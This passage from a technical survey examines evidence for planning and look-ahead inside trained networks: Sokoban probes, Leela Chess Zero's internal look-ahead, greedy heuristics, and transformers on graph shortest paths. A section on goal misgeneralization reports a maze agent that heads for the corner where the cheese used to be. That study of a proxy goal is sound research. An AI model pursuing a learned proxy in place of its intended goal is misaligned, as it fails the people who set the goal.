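Behaviour labels made these findings possible, but they record only what the agent ended up doing, not the plans it considered and dropped. When Bush and colleagues' probe shows a box going down a corridor and the agent later takes another route, the F1 score counts those predictions as errors. The score therefore can't distinguish abandoned plans, which are some of the most interesting evidence about how the agent plans, from noise.

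Bush and colleagues argue that many of these mistakes are intermediate stages of planning, since later updates almost always correct them. One could test this further by checking how often the wrong arrows form a connected route from a box to a target. Random errors would rarely form such a route, but a probe that had learned what routes usually look like might sometimes produce one.

Behaviour labels also reflect later changes of plan. Suppose the two equal paths are each ten squares long and, at the first step, the network has a complete plan to take the right-hand one. A probe that reads this plan perfectly marks those ten squares with arrows and the ten on the left with "never". The agent then walks three squares to the right, turns round and goes left. Scored against the behaviour labels, the probe is right about three squares and wrong about the other 17. To score well, it would have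 to predict the change of plan, which the network may not represent until it happens.

A low score at the start of an episode can therefore mean that the network has no plan yet, that it has a plan it will later drop, or that the probe reads the plan badly. The length of the decoded chains helps test the first possibility. To tell the other two apart, a researcher can edit the early plan to strengthen it, as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues did on the two equal paths, and see whether the agent then carries it out.

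A probe could score perfectly without finding everything needed to play. The box labels don't give the order in which the agent will move the boxes, or its path from one box to the next. Each square's label also records only one future event, so if two boxes will cross the square in different directions, the label covers only the first crossing. Two plans that differ only in what happens afterwards can therefore have identical labels.

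Failed levels cause another problem. When the agent has made a level unsolvable, it tends to walk in cycles until time runs out, so the labels for its movement describe the cycling. In one level that it could still have solved, it kept swapping two boxes on the same target. Labels from that episode describe the swapping, but they can't show whether the network ever represented a solution.

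## Chess positions with one winning line, and winning lines found but not played

The Sokoban studies took their labels from what the agent did later in the episode. This works less well in chess, because the agent's later moves depend on its opponent's replies. Researchers looking for look-ahead in a chess network therefore went back to solver labels. To avoid mismatches between solver and agent, they kept only positions where the agent finds the solver's move. A later study examined some of the positions they had excluded and found look-ahead there too.

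### A network with a place for every square

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine designed like AlphaZero. A neural network suggests moves, and a tree search tries out continuations, starting with those the network rates highly. The studies below mostly examine the network without the search. Its policy head, the part that produces moves, gives every legal move a probability. The network plays well even on its own. A Lichess bot that used a slightly smaller network of this kind without search reached a rating above 2600, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

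Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A language model keeps a list of activations for each piece of text, while Leela keeps one for each of the 64 squares. In each of its 15 layers, 24 attention heads carry information between squares. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, which set how much one square receives from another. After the last layer, the score of an ordinary move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. So if the network represents a future move, that move's target square is a good place to look for it.

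### Keeping the puzzles that Leela solves

To test this guess, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. In one example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook moves to h4 to give checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

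Three filters reduced the puzzles to 22,500:

- a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gives no more than 10% to any of the player's moves in the line;
- Leela gives at least 50% to each of those moves when it reaches the position;
- the weaker network gives at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so the reply is fairly obvious.

The weaker network filters out puzzles that simple heuristics can solve. Leela must also solve each puzzle, because when it fails, nobody knows which line it may be following. It might be looking ahead along a losing line, and a probe for the winning line would miss this.

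By design, the agreement rate in these puzzles is 100%, and Leela would also play the solver's third move if the game reached it. Because the two never disagree, a probe can't distinguish the optimal third move from the one Leela would play. But a representation of either would be evidence of look-ahead if Leela uses it to choose its first move.

### Three kinds of evidence for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues first used activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered boards by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. They looked for a change that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network. Such a change should matter only to a player that analyses the position more deeply. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from Leela's run on the altered board into its run on the original.

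The effect is measured in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The squares of the first move and of the altered piece were bound to matter, so they were counted separately. Among the remaining squares, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which takes 50% to 37%. In the knight example, the network's choice of the knight move depends heavily on what it stores at h4, where nothing will happen until the rook arrives.

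That information has to reach the first move's target square to affect the move, and one head in layer 12 seems to carry it there. One of the head's weights lets the first target square receive information from the third. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, even though the whole network has about 1.5 million such weights. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once had a much smaller effect.

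Jenner and colleagues also found attention heads whose weights follow the moves of one type of piece, including 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continue after the third move, they blocked the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of the square it moves to. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network works out what the piece would do from its new square.

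The third main result is that a probe given the target square of Leela's first move could predict the target square of the third move. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Together with the patching results, this suggests that Leela represents the third move and uses it. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela searches, because they didn't test whether it compares several lines.

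### What the selection costs

The 22,500 puzzles are 2.5% of the set Jenner and colleagues started with, which already consisted of unusual positions. Each has exactly one winning move, so the findings don't cover ties. They also don't cover quiet positions, where several reasonable moves lead to similar games, or positions that Leela gets wrong. Leela might choose most of its moves in a normal game without look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

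The filters also unintentionally changed the mix of puzzles. The first and second moves have the same target square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The weaker network is probably worse at solving puzzles with sacrifices, so removing the puzzles it can solve leaves a higher proportion of these.

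Most of the effects are much weaker in puzzles where the two squares differ. For the head in layer 12, the comparison reverses in those puzzles, and removing the other 4,095 weights has a larger effect than removing the single one. Puzzles where the two squares are the same outnumber the others nearly five to one in the selected set, whereas the original puzzles were split almost evenly. The average effects would therefore probably have been smaller with the original mix, even if Leela had solved every puzzle.

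*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* sorts the puzzles by which moves share a target square and finds that the network handles the groups differently. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first target square and the player then moves elsewhere. When all three squares differ, no single head stands out. The same head also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and another head in that layer matters more when it doesn't. A researcher who studied only one of these groups could reach the wrong conclusion about which parts of the network look ahead, or whether any do.

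The same study extends the tests to longer lines. Patching the fifth move's target square has a clear effect in some groups and almost none in others. The effect for the seventh move is small, and a probe for that move does only slightly better than on a random network, so seven moves seems to be close to the limit. The head in layer 12 responds to similar patterns of captures whether they occur at moves one to three or at moves three to five. This could reflect a general procedure that the network applies at different depths, or a learned pattern that it recognises wherever it occurs. The paper leaves open whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and the same difficulty affects circuit claims in general.

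### Testing a second line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* tests whether Leela considers more than one line, using positions where the network gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. One of these moves must begin the principal variation. The network must also assign high probability to each line's continuation, neither line can be a quick checkmate, and the important squares must be distinct. Only about 600 of roughly four million Lichess puzzles meet all the conditions.

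In these positions, patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. This is evidence that later moves in both lines affect the network's choice, because if it looked ahead along only one line, patching that square in the other line should make no difference. However, the groups of puzzles were small, with 36 to 111 in each.

One move becoming more likely as the other becomes less likely is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that makes one move less likely makes the others more likely. If two moves share all the probability, lowering the log odds of one by 0.5 raises those of the other by exactly 0.5. Two separate mechanisms, each supporting the first move of its own line, would produce the same result with no comparison before the final output. This counts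 as search only if choosing the move with the higher score is enough to count.

The study also found that in some puzzles where Leela preferred a different first move, the head in layer 12 still carried information from the third square to the first along the principal variation. Leela seemed to be looking ahead along the winning line without playing it, which is relevant to the decision to discard failures.

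### Solutions that disappear before the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of such cases. They used a method called the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped partway. After a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed what remained to the policy head. The method needs no training, so, unlike a probe, it can't learn to solve the puzzle itself. The policy head does receive activations unlike its usual ones. But in a tournament between the layers, ratings rose from 609 after layer 0, the first layer, to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the complete network, so the moves read from the earlier layers are meaningful.

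Sandmann and colleagues applied nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, but kept what they call forgotten puzzles, where the winning move was Leela's top choice after some intermediate layer but not at the output. Leela also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the position arose, so it can finish the line if someone else starts it. There were 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

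In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two by giving up the queen for a piece on f1. These are the probabilities that the network gives to three queen moves after various layers:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Capture on h2 (loses) | 23.8% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
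| Retreat to c8 (loses) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

After layer 12, the network strongly favours the winning capture. Two layers later, its top move is a losing retreat that it had previously given very little probability.

The gap is smaller in another forgotten checkmate, where the agent gives a pawn move a probability of 36.12% and the winning queen sacrifice 35.99%. An agent that always plays its top choice fails this puzzle, but one that samples its moves from these probabilities solves it more than a third of the time. A test that counts only top choices scores this puzzle the same as the one in the table.

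Ties between winning moves can't explain the failures. Across the forgotten puzzles, the network gives an average of 16.9% of its probability to the solution and only 0.7% to other moves that Stockfish rates as winning. Most of the rest goes to moves that draw, lose or give one side a slight edge.

### Look-ahead in puzzles that Leela fails

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on the forgotten puzzles, with similar results. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Removing the single weight in layer 12 lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and in 61.6% it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights. In the puzzle in the table, removing that weight lowered the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. The probe for the third move was 79%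 accurate, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

The probe's lower accuracy on the forgotten puzzles may have causes other than weaker look-ahead. Probes on a random network also did worse on these puzzles, so the third move may be harder to predict there. The probe for forgotten puzzles also had fewer than half as many training examples. However, the 79% may overstate what the network has worked out, because the probe received the target square of the correct first move, which Leela did not choose. Its accuracy shows that the follow-up can be recovered given that square, but not that the network had singled the square out. The patching and attention results don't depend on the probe, and are better evidence that the network uses the line.

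Researchers discard Leela's failures because they don't know in advance which line it is following when it fails. These results show that they can test for one candidate, the solver's line. If they infer from Leela's move alone that it didn't find the winning line, many of their conclusions will be false negatives. Behaviour labels would not help here because they follow the move the network chose. In these chess puzzles, solver labels reveal plans that behaviour labels hide, whereas the reverse was true in Sokoban.

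### Whether the layers found the solution by chance

Another explanation is that the intermediate layers never solved the puzzles. Fourteen layers come before the output, and a puzzle counts as forgotten if any one of them ranks the winning move first. Suppose each layer picked at random among five captures and checks, one of which wins. The chance that at least one layer picks the winning move is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or 96%. Neighbouring layers usually rank moves similarly, so the true rate would be lower, but a simple bias towards captures and checks could still produce many forgotten puzzles.

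In the table's example, the winning capture is already on top after layer 0, when the network gives 98% of its probability to four queen captures. The network seems unlikely to have worked out a checkmate by then. The jump from 60% to 88% in layer 12 is more interesting, because that layer contains the head that carries information back from the third move. The timing alone doesn't prove that the head caused the jump, though.

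Sandmann and colleagues tested the chance explanation in two steps, first measuring how often look-ahead is present. They counted it as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the solution further than 95% of patches to random squares did. This was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test, compared with the roughly 5% expected if that square were no more important than a random one.

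A puzzle could pass this test even if the layer's top move came from a preference for captures, with look-ahead adding only a little support. So they also tested whether look-ahead was necessary. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move was still on top after layer 13, removed particular attention weights, and counted how often the winning move lost first place:

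| Weights removed | Winning move loses first place |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead weight in the layer 12 head | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other weights in that head | 9.8% |
| That head's largest other weight | 5.8% |
| Look-ahead weights in two heads, in layers 12 and 13 | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

Chance can't explain the difference between 44.4% and 7.5%. In many of these puzzles, the winning move was top-ranked because information about the third move had reached the first. The result also holds without requiring look-ahead to be present, with 32.2% against 8.4% in 3,781 puzzles.

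44.4% of 2,068 is about 920 puzzles, or 11% of the forgotten set. This is a minimum, because information can travel by other routes and the experiment covered less than a quarter of the puzzles. But many of the rest could be lucky hits, particularly those where the winning move no longer ranked first even before the last layer. Sandmann and colleagues describe the network as solving these puzzles internally. The evidence supports this well for some puzzles, but for the set as a whole it seems safer to conclude that look-ahead along the winning line is usually present.

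Besides the policy head, Leela has a value head that estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head estimates a higher chance of winning after the solution than after Leela's top move when it is given the position after each. At the puzzle position, before either move, its average estimated chance of winning is 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues note that this is what one would expect if the value head averages over the moves the policy is likely to play. The value head's estimate for the original position therefore gives no sign that the network has found a win.

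### A preference for safe moves

If look-ahead favours the winning move, something else in the network must favour a different move, and the moves give a clue to what it is. In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and most solutions begin with a check, a capture or both. Leela chooses a quiet move in 68.3% of them. In one puzzle, the probability of a winning rook sacrifice falls from 88% after layer 10 to 12% at the output, where two rook moves that give up nothing are more probable. Stockfish rates the position after either of these safer moves as roughly equal, so playing one gives up the win.

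Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this was a general tendency by measuring how each layer's preferred moves would change features of the position, such as king safety. They used formulas from an old version of Stockfish and 10,000 positions from ordinary engine games. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

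They then tried to counteract the tendency. They used the ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way after layer 13. Leela then played the solution in 71.7% of forgotten puzzles. They had not used any of these puzzles to choose the direction or size of the push.

Leela's score on the forgotten puzzles was zero by definition, so any change could only improve it. A set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles gives a fairer test. On these, the push raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, clearly more than pushes in random directions did. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed before, but failed 129 it had previously solved.

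Even so, recovering a solution doesn't prove that the network had already found it. In the ordinary set, the push led the network to solve 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that, of the 519 newly solved puzzles, about 280 were forgotten ones and about 240 had not been solved at any layer. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so making a network more aggressive will help it solve some of them whether or not it has looked ahead.

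Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the push merely favours captures, checks and sacrifices. Features that better separate these moves from others tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety features worked better than this relationship predicts, and the feature for the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction by the most. So a preference for safety probably contributes to the failures, though the experiment doesn't identify how the network implements it. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranks first just before the last step of the last layer.

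### Whether the safe move was what training asked for

Leela might also choose safe moves because it didn't learn from puzzle solutions. Its policy head learns to match how often the tree search visits each move, so if that search avoided sacrifices, the network would learn to avoid them too. The retreat in the table would then be the correct answer by the standard used in training.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the training search on every forgotten puzzle with its original settings. The solution received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. Leela's objective therefore favors the solver's move in almost all of these puzzles, and the failures come from the network. Positions like these probably never came up in its training games. Playing safe may work well in ordinary games, and the network may also do it in the rare positions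 where it is wrong.

The last layer adds more solutions than it drops. Across forgotten and solved puzzles together, the network finds the winning move in 73% of cases with the last layer included, and would find it in about 68% if it stopped after layer 13. The last layer looks harmful on forgotten puzzles alone, where the choice after layer 13 was closer to the training target than the final output was in 77.5% of cases. But Sandmann and colleagues selected these puzzles because the output was wrong, which guarantees that earlier layers will compare well with it. On solved puzzles, layer 13 was closer in only 7.3% of cases.

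### What look-ahead predicts about the next move

Finding look-ahead along a line does not show that the network will play it. Suppose a researcher has only Jenner and colleagues' results, and predicts that Leela will play the winning move whenever the patching test shows that the third move's target square is important. In the selected puzzles, this prediction is always right, because the selection removed every puzzle where it could have been wrong.

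If the forgotten puzzles were included and the test came out positive in 85.9% of both sets, Leela would play the winning move in 73% of puzzles with a positive result and 73% of those with a negative one. The test result would then carry no information about whether Leela plays the winning move. Concluding from the selected puzzles that look-ahead decides Leela's move would be a false positive, even though the look-ahead is real and affects the probabilities. To predict the move, the researcher would also have to measure how strongly the rest of the network favours a different move.

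Leela's move also depends on whether the network plays alone or with the engine's tree search. With the search on, the engine plays the solution in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it may examine 8 positions, 92.0% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048. The network and the look-ahead inside it are the same in each case. Labelling these puzzles by the full engine's moves would therefore mark nearly all of them as solved, while labelling them by the network's own moves marks them all as failures.

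## Heuristics that produce optimal moves without search

The evidence that a chess network looks ahead came from changing its activations, because its moves alone could not show this. Moves are weak evidence of search in most tasks, and in some they are no evidence because an agent that considers only its next move can play just as well as one that examines every route.

### A greedy rule that is never wrong

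Take a rectangular grid with no interior walls. If the goal is x columns and y rows away, the Manhattan distance is d = x + y. A move to another cell changes either x or y by one, so it changes d by one, and no route can take fewer than d moves. Some move always reduces d until the agent arrives, because a step towards the goal's column or row never leaves the grid. Repeating such steps therefore reaches the goal in exactly d moves, and with a reward of −1 per move

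Q*(s,a) = −1 − d(s′).

This value is highest when the new cell s′ is one step nearer to the goal. The optimal moves are therefore exactly those that reduce the distance, and a greedy agent that takes any such move is optimal in every cell. If it also breaks ties the same way as a full search, the two make identical moves on open grids of any size.

A U-shaped wall separates them. Here S is the start, G the goal and # a wall:

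```
. . . . . . .
. . # # # . .
S . . . # . G
. . # # # . .
. . . . . . .
```

The shortest route takes ten moves and goes either above or below the wall. The greedy agent moves right three times, enters the pocket, and then has no move that reduces its distance to the goal.

An average over cells would partly hide this failure. Suppose the agent moves sideways whenever that reduces the distance and the cell is free, and otherwise tries up or down. It picks an optimal move in 22 of the 27 open cells outside the goal (81%), on a board designed to defeat it. Its first move from S is also optimal, but it never reaches the goal from S or from seven other cells.

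The wall rules out this greedy heuristic, but not every heuristic that works without search. An agent that treats dead ends as solid and walks round whatever is in its way would also get from S to G in ten moves, without comparing the two ways round. Distinguishing that agent from one that searches would require another board, on which one way round is longer than the other.

When an agent's moves match a solver's on a set of states, the match supports only claims that are true of every rule that would produce those moves. On open grids, every optimal rule moves towards the goal, so optimal play is evidence that the agent does too. It isn't evidence that the agent compares routes, because a rule that doesn't compare routes can also play optimally, and testing more open grids wouldn't change that. Researchers can dismiss some rules as implausible based on what they know about networks rather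 than on the agent's moves. For example, a table with an entry for every possible grid would not fit in the network.

Trained networks learn rules of this kind. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on graphs with 20 nodes and random edges to decide which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. The networks got every pair right on almost all new random graphs. They almost never got every pair right on graphs made of two separate chains, or of two separate groups with every possible edge inside them.

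The networks were deep enough for the chains. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle paths of up to 3ᴸ edges, and the chains needed only nine. They attribute the failure to training on graphs with paths longer than this limit, which rewarded the heuristic that two nodes with many neighbours are probably connected. Networks trained only on graphs within the limit learned the exact method. Tests on new random graphs would not have exposed the heuristic.

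### Shortest paths without a visible search

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of transformers that find shortest paths almost perfectly. They generated about 12 million connected graphs with 3 to 10 nodes, all of different shapes, and set aside 20% for testing. Each training example listed a graph's edges, a source and a target, followed by one shortest path, even if several tied. The researchers used about a million training examples and 500,000 test queries.

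They also shuffled the edges and renamed the nodes each time, which prevents a model from memorising a fixed graph as a shortcut. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes transformers that were trained on pieces of a fixed graph. These transformers first memorised the whole graph, and may have followed probable paths rather than the shortest ones.

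Two-layer networks learned the task, reaching 99.42% accuracy, while one-layer networks did not. Cohen and colleagues measured the total probability the network gave to all the shortest paths, so splitting probability between tied paths did not lower its score. Most of the queries it did poorly on had many paths only slightly longer than the shortest.

The network was trained on only one path per query, but it spread its probability over tied paths, giving more than half to one and progressively smaller shares to the rest. With two tied paths, this is little evidence of an uneven split, since the larger share is always at least half of their total. With seven, an even split would give each path about 14%, so the network clearly favored some paths over others. It probably spread its probability because the shuffling hid whatever the solver had used to break the tie.

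Cohen and colleagues found no evidence of dynamic programming, which builds up shortest distances node by node and reuses them. (Other researchers have found networks that implement a parallel path-finding method.) Instead, they found two attention heads in the second layer that focused on particular edges. In the four-head network, one head attended to edges at the path's current node about 26 times as strongly as to other edges, and the other attended to edges at the target about 24 times as strongly.

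These heads read an embedding, a list of numbers that the first layer produces for each edge. Cohen and colleagues compared distances between edges in this embedding with distances in a spectral embedding, which comes from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. In the four-head network, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.92.

### The spectral algorithm on a ring of five nodes

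Cohen and colleagues used these findings to build an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation. It first converts the graph into its line graph, where every edge becomes a node and two nodes are linked if the original edges share an end. It then forms the normalised Laplacian, a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) for each linked pair i and j, and 0 elsewhere, where dᵢ is the number of links at node i. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns one number to every original edge. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues have similar values on neighbouring edges, so the algorithm uses the first k of them as coordinates.

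Starting at the source, it repeats three steps:

1. Collect the edges at the current node and the edges at the target.
2. Measure the distance from each edge in the first group to each edge in the second.
3. Find the closest pair and move along its edge from the first group.

Take a ring of five nodes in the order S, A, T, C, B. The short way from S to T goes through A, and the long way goes through B and C. The line graph is also a ring of five, and the first two eigenvectors are a cosine and a sine wave around it. Leaving out a common scale factor, the coordinates are:

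| Edge | First eigenvector | Second eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| SA | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| AT | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| TC | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| CB | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| BS | 0.31 | −0.95 |

At S, the algorithm can take SA or BS, and the target's edges are AT and TC:

| Pair | Distance with k = 1 | Distance with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SA and AT | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| SA and TC | 1.81 | 1.90 |
| BS and AT | 0.00 | 1.90 |
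| BS and TC | 1.12 | 1.90 |

With two eigenvectors, SA and AT are the closest pair, so the algorithm moves to A. There, AT belongs to both groups and has a distance of zero from itself, so the next move is to T. With one eigenvector, BS and AT coincide, and the algorithm sets off the wrong way, towards B. (The ring is a special case, since its first two eigenvalues are equal and another program might return a different first eigenvector.)

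The algorithm is a greedy rule with a better measure of distance, and it never lays out and evaluates a route. If the distances were exact, greedy steps would be optimal on any graph, for the same reason they are on the open grid.

### Whether the network uses this algorithm

Spectral Line Navigation found a shortest path for 99.32% of the test set, and the network did for 99.42%. Their similar accuracy doesn't show that the network uses Spectral Line Navigation, because any two methods that are each right on more than 99% of queries must both be right on more than 98% of them.

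The 99.32% figure is also hard to interpret, because Cohen and colleagues seem to have chosen the number of eigenvectors, k, separately for each graph by checking when the algorithm found the shortest path. They report that one eigenvector was enough for roughly 80% of graphs and that the others needed more. In an appendix, they count how many the algorithm needed, allowing anything from one up to the number of edges. They give no rule for choosing k in advance.

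Such retries can raise a score a lot. If the first try succeeds on 80% of graphs and each further try solves half of the remaining graphs, five more tries bring the total to 99.4%. The network gets no retries, so a fairer test would fix k beforehand, perhaps at four, which best matched the embeddings in three of the four networks.

Even with two fair scores, the useful question is whether the errors coincide. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculate how often two unrelated decision makers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would both be right or both be wrong:

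p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If the network's 99.42% and the algorithm's 99.32% are the shares of the 500,000 queries that each answers correctly, both are correct on at least 98.7% of them. The network fails about 2,900 queries and the algorithm about 3,400. They would share about 20 failures if their errors were unrelated, and about 2,900 if their errors overlapped as much as possible. Cohen and colleagues don't report how many they share.

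Geirhos and colleagues score the comparison with error consistency, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that the score is always 0 if exactly one of the two makes no errors. It therefore can't be used to compare an imperfect network with an exact solver, only with a candidate method that also makes mistakes. They also show that the score is noisy near perfect accuracy. With 1,000 queries and six or seven failures each, a single shared failure would raise it from about 0 to 0.15.

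A large overlap between the queries that the network and the algorithm get wrong wouldn't be conclusive either, because queries with many near-shortest paths are hard for almost any approximate method. It would be stronger evidence if both produced the same wrong path. Researchers could also check whether the network and the algorithm pick the same path when several are tied for shortest.

The embeddings are better evidence than the accuracy, but other explanations could also account for them. Any embedding that puts neighbouring edges close together will resemble a spectral one to some extent, and Cohen and colleagues don't check whether simpler measures, such as the number of steps between edges, match equally well. The match was also weakest in the eight-head network, although more heads generally meant higher accuracy. The most direct test would be to edit the embeddings so that a different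 edge is closest to the target, and see whether the network chooses that edge.

### A prediction about width that came true

Cohen and colleagues also used the algorithm to predict the width the network would need, meaning the number of activations at each position. The matrix has one row per edge, and a graph with 10 nodes can have up to 45 edges, so they reasoned that the width would have to exceed 45. Networks with a width of 64 or more learned the task, and one with a width of 32 failed. When they limited the graphs to 15 or 25 edges, the network with a width of 32 also learned the task, but with a limit of 35 edges it failed again.

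This is good support, because the prediction could have been wrong and the second experiment tested it from the opposite direction. But the widths they tried only place the threshold between 32 and 64. It is also unclear why a method that mostly needs one to four coordinates per edge should require 45. The networks had four attention heads, so in the usual design a width of 32 leaves only eight numbers for each head, and that might be the obstacle instead. Training a narrow network with one head would test this.

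Other methods also need more width for larger graphs. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for transformers of fixed depth, the required width grows in proportion to the number of nodes for some tasks and nearly as fast as its square for others. These transformers receive one node at a time instead of one edge, and the results don't give a threshold for 10 nodes. Still, they make it likely that a narrow network would fail on large enough graphs, whichever method it used.

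The need for two layers doesn't single out the spectral algorithm either. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that two layers are enough for an efficient depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck and then backtracks, whereas a one-layer network must be much larger to do this on dense graphs. This result shows that a shallow network can search if it produces its moves one at a time, although depth-first search is not a candidate here because it doesn't generally find shortest paths.

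### When the corner and the goal were the same place

A rule can also match the solver's moves because its target happens to coincide with the goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

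The agent still had to find its way through the maze, so this is not a case of playing well without planning. But in every training maze, the shortest route to the cheese was also the shortest route to the corner, so a solver would return the same moves for both. *CoinRun* (2023) makes the same point formally for a platform game with a coin at the right-hand end of each level: if two rewards are equal on all the training levels, they produce the same policy on those levels.

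Varying the training levels helped, but by different amounts. In the platform game, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

Later work showed that "it learned to go to the corner" was too simple a description. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested one of these networks on about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The network had been trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The network's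 choice of target therefore depended partly on the maze's layout.

They also found 11 channels that track the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move where the routes separate changed in 40% of cases. With activations from a maze where the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. So the network represents the cheese's location and uses it to choose moves, even though it sometimes goes to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the maze to test training methods, with an adjustable probability that the cheese is outside the corner.

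### What competence at many goals guarantees

Each of these heuristics fails under some change to the task, so an agent that succeeds at enough different tasks arguably can't be relying on heuristics alone. *General agents contain world models* proves a version of this, showing that such an agent must contain a model of its environment.

The theorem applies to an agent that can be given different goals. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the length of its longest sequence. The environment must have finitely many states, fixed rules and at least two actions, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. For every goal of depth up to n, where n is more than 1, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

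Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to a certain other state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for a depth of 11 and 0.07 for a depth of 101.

The proof gives the agent bets. Suppose the floor is slippery and moving up from a certain cell succeeds 70% of the time. The agent must try the move ten times and choose between two goals, succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of them. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and on "at most k" from k = 7, and we can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7.

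The depth condition is essential, because the paper also proves that an agent needs no such model if it only has to get its next state right. The theorem doesn't cover Sokoban or chess, because the agent can't undo a push into a corner or a capture, which makes some states unreachable from others, and because agents trained for those games pursue only one goal.

Other work relaxes some of the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below ½, and to environments the agent only partly observes. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals. The original paper's experiments also suggest that the conditions can be relaxed. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents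 failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error.

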